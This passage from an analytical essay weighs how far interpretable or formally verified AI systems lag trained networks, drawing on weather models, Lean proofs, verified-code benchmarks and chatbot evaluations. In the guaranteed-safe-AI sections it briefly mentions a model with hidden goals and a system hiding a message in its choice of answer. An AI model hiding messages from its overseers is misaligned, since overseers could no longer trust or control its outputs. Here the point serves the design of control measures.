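The lag shrinks over the first three rows only because all three levels take their analyzable-side date from the same release, Steerling-8B. A weaker interpretable model might have reached 48.2 earlier. The third row is the fairest because it uses the highest level that Steerling-8B reached. Even there, 24 months is a minimum, since an open model missing from the comparison may have scored 51.6 before Gemma did. The lag is longer if the comparison includes models of any size, since GPT-4 was far above this level in March 2023, almost three years before Steerling-8B came out.

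Without the two mathematics tests, Steerling-8B scores below LLaMA 2, so the 31 months in the first row becomes "more than 31 months".

Making Steerling-8B interpretable probably explains only part of its two-year lag. If its G were between 2 and 6, the formula would give a lag of 4 to 20 months, depending on G and on whether r is 3 or 10. The rest could come from other causes, such as a training budget half the size of LLaMA 2's. A customer choosing between finished models faces the full two years whatever the cause, but someone judging the design should count only the part due to interpretability.

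### Weather forecasts, where the unit is a day

Meteorologists have compared equation-based models with trained networks every day for several years. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of each. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates how the atmosphere will change from the laws of physics, with approximations for processes too small to simulate directly, such as individual clouds. Its network, AIFS, learned from decades of past weather. Each part of the IFS program represents a known process, so a meteorologist can look for the cause of a bad forecast. IFS is analyzable in this sense, although it provides no proof that a forecast is right.

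Forecasters often express skill as lead time, the number of days ahead a model can predict before its accuracy falls below a fixed threshold. If one model reaches that threshold after 7 days and another after 7⅓, the second leads by a third of a day. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks led IFS by roughly that much in predicting the large-scale flow of the atmosphere.

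Dividing the lead in days by the yearly progress of the equation-based models converts it to years. Their forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so today's six-day forecast is as good as the five-day forecast was ten years ago. At that pace, IFS would take a little over three years to gain a third of a day.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tropical cyclones. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its network predicted track, strength and extent about as well three days ahead as earlier models did two days ahead. From the yearly errors of two leading equation-based models, one for track and one for strength, the company found that an improvement of this size would take about ten years at the trend of the last 20 years.

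The lag can also be estimated from percentage improvements. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that IFS forecasts of temperature near the ground have improved by about 1% a year and that AIFS improves on IFS by another 10–15%. If the error keeps shrinking by 1% a year, IFS will need 10 to 16 years to catch up. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, IFS has cut its error by 40% since 1985 and AIFS is 10% better, so the lag is about eight years.

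| What is forecast | Networks' lead | Lag of equation-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale flow | a third of a day | about 3 years |
| Temperature 1.5 km up | 10% lower error | about 8 years |
| Temperature near the ground | 10–15% lower error | 10–16 years |
| Tropical cyclones | about a day | about 10 years |

Unlike the 24 months for Steerling-8B, these lags are all extrapolations, because the equation-based models have not yet reached the networks' level. The observed lower bound is much shorter, at a little over 15 months. That is how long AIFS had been ahead operationally between entering full operation in February 2025 and Haiden's talk in June 2026.

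Progress in IFS is also uneven. A single upgrade in November 2024 improved one-day ensemble forecasts of winter temperature in the northern hemisphere by 11%, as much as in a typical decade. It improved ten-day forecasts by only 2%. (An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.) Haiden expects another major improvement in near-ground temperature in 2027. One or two such upgrades could substantially reduce the 10-to-16-year gap if AIFS did not improve.

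For some users there is no lag at all. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better than IFS but generally makes larger errors in their strength, because it forecasts them as too weak. Google DeepMind's network does not have this problem, so the lag depends on which network is the baseline. AIFS is also worse in mountainous areas. It works on a grid of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for IFS, and in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* ECMWF calls the physics-based system "indispensable" for fine detail.

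AIFS also depends on equation-based modeling, so the two systems are not independent competitors. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with an equation-based model, and it starts each forecast from the state of the atmosphere estimated by IFS. ECMWF could still issue forecasts without AIFS, but AIFS would need another source for its starting conditions if ECMWF switched off IFS.

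### When a lag in years misleads

A lag is a gap divided by a speed, so it can be long because the gap is large or because progress is slow. An error 10–15% higher is a modest penalty for most users of a temperature forecast, but it looks large when expressed as "10 to 16 years behind". Language models improve quickly, so a short lag can mean a large gap. Epoch AI's four months between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's test of whether models can understand photographs of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If that progress was steady, a seven-month lag on the test would mean a gap of 36 percentage points.

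A short lag also doesn't measure the distance to today's best system. As yaroslavvb points out, GLM-5.2 reached a score of 51 only 3.4 months after the frontier did, but the best closed model then available, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An analyzable system could likewise match a two-year-old network on the day somebody releases a far better one.

If progress speeds up, a constant lag in years means a growing difference in capability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that better methods and larger budgets together now have the same effect as using about 15 times more computation each year. It speculates that every tenfold increase raises an AI system by about 1.2 standard deviations relative to human professionals, besides making it faster and cheaper to copy. On those figures, a two-year lag amounts to about 2.8 standard deviations, roughly the difference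 between a median professional and the best of 400.

Redwood Research also guesses that, in the first year after AI fully takes over AI research, the field could make as much progress as it would in about five years at the earlier pace. If an analyzable system stayed exactly one year behind throughout that year, its disadvantage would still grow from the equivalent of 15 times less computation to the equivalent of about a million times less.

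## Finding the share of tasks that can be formally specified

Benchmark ratios, compute-equivalent gaps and lags usually leave out the tasks that the analyzable system cannot attempt. Suppose a verified planner draws up a railway's timetable 20% better than a trained network does, but cannot answer passengers' letters, brief the press or negotiate with the unions, as the network can. The planner scores 120% on the shared task, but a railway that replaced the network with it would lose most of what the network does.

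### Weighting by coverage

Coverage is the share of tasks, weighted by their value, that the analyzable system can take on with its assurance intact. Combining it with performance gives a coverage-weighted score:

S = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₙrₙ

Each v is one task's share of the total value, so the v's add up to 1. Each r is the analyzable system's performance on that task divided by the trained network's, and it is zero for any task the system cannot take on with assurance. If timetables make up 20% of the value of the network's work, the planner scores

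S = 0.20 × 1.20 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.24

A railway that switched completely would give up 76% of the value, although the planner wins every comparison that anyone can run.

When coverage is low, widening it usually helps more than improving performance on the work already covered. Increasing the planner's lead on timetables from 20% to 50% would raise its score only to 0.30, whereas the score would rise to 0.34 if the planner could also do another 10% of the work as well as the network.

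The railway could also keep the network for everything else. Together the two systems would deliver 104% of the original value (0.24 + 0.80), but less than a quarter of that would come with assurance. An evaluator should report both 0.24 and 1.04, since either alone would mislead a buyer.

Benchmark scores have no true zero, so r in the formula should compare the value of the work, not test scores. Coverage also depends on how the work is divided. If a job has five steps of equal value and the system covers four, coverage is 80% by step but zero for a customer who needs assurance about the finished job.

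### How a guarantee works, and where it breaks

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". One of their examples is translating an old program from the language C into Rust, a newer language that rules out many memory errors. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers supply the world model, which here states what inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.
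2. They write a safety specification in the world model's terms. The new program must behave like the old one and contain none of the listed kinds of security hole.
3. A trained network proposes a translation, by any method it likes.
4. The verifier looks for a proof that the translation meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. For less tidy problems, it may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.
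5. A gatekeeper releases the translation only if the proof is valid.
6. In physical systems such as cars, a monitor then checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switches to a backup if they don't.

Now suppose the task is to give advice that is never harmful. The network can still write the advice, but nobody can complete step 2, so even a better verifier would have no statement to prove.

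The missing specification also makes the world model harder to build. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and the model would have to include them. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the system believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a trained network. They could also use a measurable proxy for harm, such as complaints, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy often stops tracking what it stands for once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

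Some of their own example specifications are English sentences that somebody would still have to turn into mathematics. The one for a medical system requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, and the one for a household robot requires that no harm come to people.

### Specifying a limit instead of the whole task

A safety limit is often much easier to specify than the task itself. Nobody has a formula for good driving, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything. Dalrymple and colleagues list other limits that need no elaborate specification, such as blocking computer logins without the right credentials, making AI chips work only in a permitted place, and preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, one of the group, suggests giving the synthesiser a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The synthesiser would then only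 have to check each request against the list, so engineers would not have to define "dangerous".

ARIA's Nora Ammann describes using a "sound overapproximation" when the world is too complicated to predict exactly. This is a model that includes every outcome that can occur, and usually some that can't, so anything that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. For example, scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. They would not need to simulate a human body. Ammann concedes that this is beyond current capabilities and that such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

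She also describes a control system that reduces how much anyone has to prove. It pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to show that the next couple of steps will leave the system in a state from which the cautious controller can recover, not that the advanced controller will behave well forever. If the verifier can't show that recovery will be possible, the cautious controller takes over.

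In the railway example, suppose engineers can specify whole tasks for 20% of the value but safety limits for 60%. If the limits block a few harmless actions and cut performance there to 95%, the coverage-weighted score is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 instead of 0.24. The higher score comes with a weaker guarantee, because a proof about a limit may show only that no two trains can be on the same track, not that the timetable is correct. Likewise, a bank could prove that its chatbot never transfers more than €100 without a human's approval, but that proof wouldn't show whether the chatbot gives good financial advice. Anyone who reports a coverage figure should therefore state whether it counts whole tasks or safety limits.

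### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Mathematics comes closest to allowing a formal specification for every task, because a conjecture is already a precise statement or nearly one. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, and the Lean version is 17 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Navier–Stokes, a problem about the equations of fluid flow, had been solved in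 September. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, while the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his group's related results because the Lean check had not finished.

A hybrid system of this kind seems to give up very little. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, gave an ordinary commercial model a set of Lean tools and no extra training. It proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a hard university competition, and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The penalty may even be negative for long proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, whose author had shared it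 with other mathematicians months before. They were still working through it when Lean's checkers had finished with Alpöge's. (The comparison is loose, since the rival author had not finished writing.)

The certificate rests on a few things that people can examine separately:

- **The statement.** A flawless proof of the wrong theorem would be worthless. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
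- **The assumptions.** Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof relies on no additional unproven ones.
- **The checker.** Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers used on this proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

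None of this explains the argument, and Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of it himself. We also can't learn anything about Claude from the certificate, since a network with hidden goals could have written the same correct proof.

### Verified code when someone supplies the specification

Computer programs are the other large body of work with formal specifications. Besides Lean, the common tools are Dafny and Verus. Dafny is a language whose verifier tries to prove automatically that code meets the conditions written beside it, and Verus does the same for Rust. Programmers usually have to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

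Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested models on writing both code and proof from a given specification. They also reported that success on an older Dafny test had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every task that at least one model solved. The best single model reached about 89%.

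*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Each has an English description, an expert-reviewed specification, working code and a Verus proof. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications and code into Lean and had AI agents write the proofs. Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, generated new problems because their system had already settled 597 of 600 tasks in an industrial collection. It proved 588 statements and showed that the other nine were false.

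| Date | What the AI received | Tool and conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Specification | Dafny | 82% |
| September 2025 | Specification | Verus | 44% |
| September 2025 | Specification | Lean | 27% |
| May 2026 | VeriContest specification and code | Verus, one attempt | 13.8% |
| October 2026 | The same, for the 50 problems with the longest proofs | Verus, up to 10 attempts | 98% |
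| October 2026 | VeriContest specification and code | Lean, up to 40 checks per theorem | 100% |
| October 2026 | Newly generated specifications, with code | Lean, 30 minutes each | 52.7% |

The jump from 13.8% to 100% overstates how much the models improved in five months. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only one attempt, whereas the agents in October could read the checker's error messages and try again. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the 50 problems in Verus, it proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Its training data may have included the published Verus proofs. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, so the agents had to find their own, which took a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each.

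The 52.7% shows that harder proof problems remain. Success ranged from 84% for statements about special cases to 31% for explicit contracts. AI agents wrote these statements, and some of the unproved ones may be false.

Large existing programs may also be feasible to verify when the proof already exists in another system. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

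A hybrid system loses so little here because the checker does not restrict how the network works. The network can try hundreds of approaches and discard most of them. Checking a finished proof is far easier than finding it, so the only penalties are the correct answers the system cannot prove and the computation spent looking for proofs. In a weight-sparse transformer, by contrast, the restriction applies to every calculation.

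### Code from a description alone

Customers rarely bring a formal specification. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the English description for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2%, and a matching specification, program and proof for only 6.8%. The relative performance r on these tasks is therefore about 0.07 for a customer who brings a description, but may be close to 1 for one who brings a specification and uses a newer model. Even if every proof had succeeded, GPT-5.5 would have failed on about 43% of the problems because its specifications were wrong.

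A system of seven cooperating agents in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) did only slightly better, succeeding in 7.8% of its attempts at the benchmark's LeetCode problems from the description alone. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models would probably write both specifications and proofs better. But most tests don't measure how well models write specifications. Of the seven earlier benchmarks that *P³* (2026) compared, only two required the model to write the specification itself.

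VeriContest also gives too high an estimate of coverage, because it excludes problems that Verus could not handle, such as those that need decimal arithmetic or complex data structures. Even without that exclusion, competitive programming is unusually easy to specify because each problem has a definite right answer, whereas most customers could not say exactly what they want from an accounting system.

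### What "verified" leaves out

Several recent results show how little a valid proof about code can mean when the specification is weak or missing.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's method for generating Dafny programs and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on a set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output, so the verifier had proved only that they would terminate and avoid certain errors, not that their answers were right.

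A condition can also be too weak. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Their own system required every program to refer to a separate specification, and 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Human review doesn't remove the problem. Xie and colleagues tested their specifications against deliberately wrong answers and found 60 that accepted some of them. One was for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. It accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

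Specifications usually leave out speed as well. *AxDafny* (2026) reports verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems, but only six of those programs passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The success rate therefore falls from 52% to 6% if programs must also pass the tests.

The proof may also be about a slightly different program from the one in use. Serbanuta and colleagues proved theorems about Lean translations of Rust code. They ran 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement between the two versions, which is good evidence that the versions match but not a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

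### The dispute over how much work this covers

In early 2025 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, criticized advocates of guarantees for changing which systems they discuss. He said they talk about closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but talk about present or near-future AI in general when arguing that guarantees are important. He granted that different advocates often make the two arguments. He also doubted that anyone could build overapproximations tight enough to be useful, and wanted to see a demonstration.

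Another commenter, who had worked on program synthesis and supports formal verification, raised the objection by asking what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used dangerous AI systems only where they could verify that the answer is correct and unique.

The uniqueness condition comes from Ammann. A system that can choose among many correct answers could hide a message in its choice. If only one answer is correct, the system can convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining. But most useful programs can be written correctly in many ways, so requiring uniqueness would drastically reduce coverage. Ammann would accept a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

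She largely concedes the point about natural language. She doesn't think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended to specify. She expects it to work for electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes, where scientists understand the system well and chaos does not dominate. Each application would be narrow, but engineers could build many of them, and verified software could protect critical infrastructure from attack. She presents the approach as one part of a portfolio, not a cure for every risk from AI.

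That position is defensible, but holding it means giving up much of the claim that systems with guarantees can stay competitive with those without. They may well be competitive on tasks in the covered share, but r is zero for all other tasks, however good the verifier becomes. These include the open-ended conversation that most people now use AI for.

Hatfield-Dodds's argument against monitoring is weaker. He called it pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is meant to detect when that model is wrong. The proofs of 2026 partly address his objection about demonstrations, since they show that AI can now do the laborious part of verification. However, none of them required a model of people or of the physical world, which is where he thought the approach would fail.

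### No good estimate of the fraction exists

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of the share of tasks that can be formally specified. The closest work is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a study of which tasks companies could train AI to do by reinforcement learning. It used an AI model to rate 17,951 tasks from a US government database covering 894 occupations. The model classed 43.9% of the tasks as physical and gave them a score of zero. It rated the rest on eight features, including how easily someone could verify the result, from 1 (even rare experts disagree) to 10 (a program can check it with certainty). Ease of verification averaged 5.2, one of the two lowest averages among the eight features.

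These ratings can't be converted into the share of tasks that can be formally specified. A task can score fairly well because an AI judge could grade it against a list of criteria, which is enough for training but falls far short of a formal specification. The averages also weight trivial and valuable tasks equally. Giving physical tasks a zero makes sense for training in software but would be wrong for safety limits, since engineers already know how to specify collision avoidance in robots. Two other AI models ranked the occupations very similarly, but that agreement doesn't show that the rankings are accurate.

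The study does offer some support for Ammann's choice of domains. Power plant operators, electricity dispatchers and air traffic controllers all scored above the median, because instruments show quickly and clearly whether the work has gone well. Chief executives and musicians scored below it.

A direct estimate would not be very expensive. Researchers could draw 200 tasks at random, with each task's chance of selection proportional to what employers pay for it. A specialist would have a day per task to write two specifications, one for the whole task and one for a useful safety limit. A second team would then look for outputs that satisfy each specification but that no customer would accept. The share of specifications for which they found no such output would be a rough ceiling on current coverage, because a system would still have to find proofs that its outputs meet the specification.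 If that share were 20%, the sampling error would be five or six percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 20% coverage from 5% or 60%.

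## Measuring the gap in open-ended language

Nobody has a formal specification for conversation, advice or most writing, just as nobody had one for the passengers' letters that the railway's verified planner could not answer. These tasks therefore count as zero in a coverage-weighted score. The zero is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a system that is nearly good enough from one that produces gibberish. To see that difference, evaluators have to use cruder measures, each of which can give absurd results.

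### Why nobody can specify a good reply

Nobody has found a formula that specifies a considerate letter. Suppose a passenger writes that a cancelled train made her miss her father's funeral. Hundreds of quite different replies would be good. That variety alone doesn't rule out a specification, because many different programs can sort a list, and they all satisfy one short formula: the output must contain the same items, in order.

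Whether a reply is good also depends on who reads it. A paragraph on the compensation rules might help one passenger and insult another. People also often discover what they want during the conversation. A passenger may start by asking for a refund, then decide she wants an apology, and finally ask how to complain to the regulator. A specification fixed at the start would describe the wrong goal for the last reply.

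This drift reduces coverage quickly. If a system can handle 90% of messages with its assurance intact, and each message is independent, only 43% of eight-message conversations (0.9⁸) stay covered throughout.

### Prediction error

Researchers often report a language model's prediction error as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens in a text. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that root, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

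The easiest language models to inspect are n-gram models, which are built only from counts of token sequences. A 5-gram model finds every place in its training text where the last four tokens occur and predicts the token that followed most often. Anyone can check a prediction by looking up those places. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) extended the method to 5 trillion tokens and removed the fixed length. Its "∞-gram" model uses the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the training data. In a test with 360 billion tokens of training text, the model assigned the correct next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching passage was at least 15 tokens long, it did so in more than 75% of cases.

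Despite its 47% accuracy, the ∞-gram model has infinite perplexity. For more than half of the tokens, the training text contains only one continuation, and the model gives it all the probability. That continuation is wrong about a quarter of the time, so roughly one token in eight gets a probability of zero. Perplexity is calculated from the product of the tokens' probabilities, so a single zero makes it infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore don't calculate a perplexity for the ∞-gram model alone. A crude fix would hold back 1% of the probability and spread it evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The wrong predictions alone would then put the perplexity at 6.5 or more, worse than the 5.69 of Llama-2 7B, a small transformer from 2023. A better fix would lower the perplexity, so the measured gap between the ∞-gram model and transformers depends partly on the fix.

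Liu and colleagues instead mixed the ∞-gram model's probabilities with a transformer's. This lowered the perplexity of the largest Llama-2, with 70 billion weights, from 4.59 to 3.96. The 13-billion version went from 5.30 to 4.41, which is better than the largest one on its own. Counting evidently captures something that these networks miss. But in preliminary experiments the mixture did not help write open-ended text and could even do harm, because the ∞-gram part sometimes supplies an irrelevant token and the text goes off topic. A few such tokens can ruin a reply while hardly changing perplexity, which is averaged over thousands of tokens. Perplexity is therefore seriously flawed as a measure of conversation, because it can improve while the replies get worse.

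Perplexity, like loss, can be compared directly only between models that use the same tokenization. If another model treated the four tokens in the example as one token with a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 256 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text equally well. Some systems have no comparable score. A program that fills in templates assigns no probabilities, and for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, researchers can estimate only an upper limit on the loss. That estimate was also a poor guide to the model's ability. Madsen and colleagues report that it stayed roughly steady late in pretraining while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

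### Human preference

Public leaderboards for chatbots show visitors two anonymous replies to the same request and ask which is better. From the votes they calculate Elo ratings, the same kind that ranked the models for tabular data. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of systems A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, so A should win 1/1.316 of the votes, or about 76%. That is roughly three wins for every loss, and each further 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

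Voting suits open-ended work because nobody has to define a good reply in advance, but it measures the gap well only if each system wins some votes. If an analyzable system loses all of its first 100 votes, its true win rate could still be as high as 3%, so the evaluator knows only that the gap is probably more than 600 points. Ratings are also relative, so a 200-point gap could separate two excellent advisers or two useless ones.

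A bigger problem is that voters reward style. A visitor can see in seconds that a reply is long, tidy, friendly and confident, but checking whether it is true might take an hour. This hurts analyzable systems more than most. Replies built from templates sound stiff, and a system that declines to answer whenever it lacks a proof will lose nearly every vote on the questions it declines, even though a buyer may want it because it declines them.

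Statisticians can correct for some of this by adding terms for length and formatting to the formula. If 80 points of a 200-point lead came from longer replies, the remaining 120 points would mean a win rate of 67% instead of 76%. The correction covers only measured features, and it can go too far because a clear layout sometimes helps the reader. The fairest vote for judging the design would compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept module, after the same instruction training for both, but nobody has trained that model.

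### Conversation tests and the ELIZA problem

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. ELIZA, a program from 1966, imitates a psychotherapist by matching patterns. For example, a rule can turn a sentence beginning "I am" into a question about how long the user has been that way. Anyone can read the rules and work out the next reply, so ELIZA is about as analyzable as a conversational program can be.

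In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested ELIZA and three large language models on two separate groups of participants. Each participant spent five minutes talking to a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The last column below is calculated by treating each decision as a match between the machine and the human, then applying the rating formula to the result.

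| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human | Rating relative to the humans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike persona | 73% | +173 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% | +42 |
| ELIZA | 23% | −210 |
| GPT-4o, as a baseline | 21% | −230 |

By this measure, replacing GPT-4o with ELIZA, a program from 1966, would be a slight improvement, so the switching penalty would be negative. But the measure doesn't cover practical tasks such as explaining a tenancy agreement, which ELIZA can't do.

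The pair's earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), had a similar result. ELIZA scored 22%, just ahead of the 20% that GPT-3.5 scored with its best instructions. GPT-4 scored from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions, and real people scored only 66%. The follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used ELIZA more sensibly, as a check on the test itself. GPT-4 could pass only if interrogators detected ELIZA more often than chance, but not GPT-4. The alternative was a fixed pass mark of 30%, which some people derive from a prediction of Turing's. The study considers that mark arbitrary, and ELIZA's 22–23% isn't very far below it.

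The test measures whether a program seems human, and a program can seem human without being useful. GPT-4o's fluent, helpful replies may well have revealed that it was a machine, whereas a curt, evasive reply could come from a bored student. GPT-4's results support this reading, because the same model scored anywhere from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes a harder version of the test that gives interrogators a strong incentive to ask demanding questions and human partners a strong incentive to prove they are human. Demanding questions would presumably expose ELIZA at once. But to do well, a machine would still have to pass itself off as a person, which a system built for assurance arguably should never do.

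### Graded text and the steering test

Graders can also score text against stated criteria, and the grader is now often another language model. Guide Labs used this method to test whether people can control what Steerling-8B writes through the named concepts that contribute to its output.

Madsen and colleagues chose 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. In one condition, they steered the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal activity. In another, they put the concept's name and description before the prompt. A model from Mistral then gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and is low if either is low.

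| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text read much worse. The further training included four short phases that taught the model to respond to an injected concept. Both of steering's scores rose, though its quality score stayed far below prompting's 1.588 and its harmonic mean ended just short of prompting's. Madsen and colleagues did not retest prompting afterward, but it would probably have improved too, because the model's MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%.

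In a smaller trial, adding the steering phases to an otherwise identical training run raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. Benchmark scores changed little. The steering phases seem mainly to have made the steered text more readable.

These scores are hard to compare between tests. In an earlier experiment with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reported a quality of 1.633 without steering, about half a point above the 1.108 in the table. The prompts differed, and the version of the model may have too. Averaging can also overstate performance. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text is good. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged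 the results, the final model's score dropped from 1.148 to 0.963.

Steerling-8B did worse in an outside test. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave models 400 patient messages and descriptions, 144 of which contained a danger such as an overdose. Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the dangerous cases in its free-text replies, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary network of similar size, flagged 65. The comparison gives Qwen an advantage because it was trained to follow instructions, whereas Nguyen described Steerling-8B, at its release a few weeks earlier, as a base model without such training.

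The attempt to correct Steerling-8B's mistakes is more informative. The model caught 47 of the 132 dangerous cases that a physician had written and missed 85. Basu and colleagues then changed the activity of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of danger. Their best setting switched those concepts off, which one would not expect from the labels. It recovered 17 missed cases but lost 25 that the model had caught, so the total fell from 47 to 39. Switching off random concepts did about as well. The best method for steering Qwen recovered 19 of 79 missed cases and lost only 4 of the 65 it had caught, so the opaque network was easier to correct.

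Basu and colleagues overwrote the concept values directly, although Guide Labs trains the model to respond to a different method, and they classified the replies by keyword search. A better method might give better results, but in this test a doctor who could see and change the relevant concepts would have gained nothing.

One possible difficulty is that steering adds the concept inside the transformer, before the layer where contributions add up. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) found that in ordinary language models, adding a single direction at four different strengths can trigger four different tasks. It also found that two directions that each work alone can trigger an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the directions to do this, so named concepts may behave more predictably. But an engineer still can't calculate what Steerling-8B's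 transformer layers will do with an injected concept.

### Specifying part of a conversation

Nobody can specify a whole conversation, but engineers could try to specify part of it, for example by setting limits on the text. A pharmacy could put a checker behind its chatbot that blocks any reply containing a dose that isn't in an approved table. This guarantee holds whatever network wrote the reply, but it covers only what the checker can recognise. The checker would miss "take twice what it says on the packet" because the phrase contains no number to look up. Catching every paraphrase requires a system that understands language, which today means a trained network, and engineers would then have to rely on test results instead of a proof.

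Steerling-8B can suppress a concept, which is a softer kind of limit. The software pushes the model's internal activity away from the concept and lowers the score of every token that the concept makes more likely. An engineer can calculate the second effect exactly, but the model may still express the idea in other words. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) concede that changing the prompt can often have the same effect as amplifying a concept, and they present suppression as the stronger case for steering. They give one example, without figures, in which the model described a computer scientist as a man until they suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", after which the description was gender neutral.

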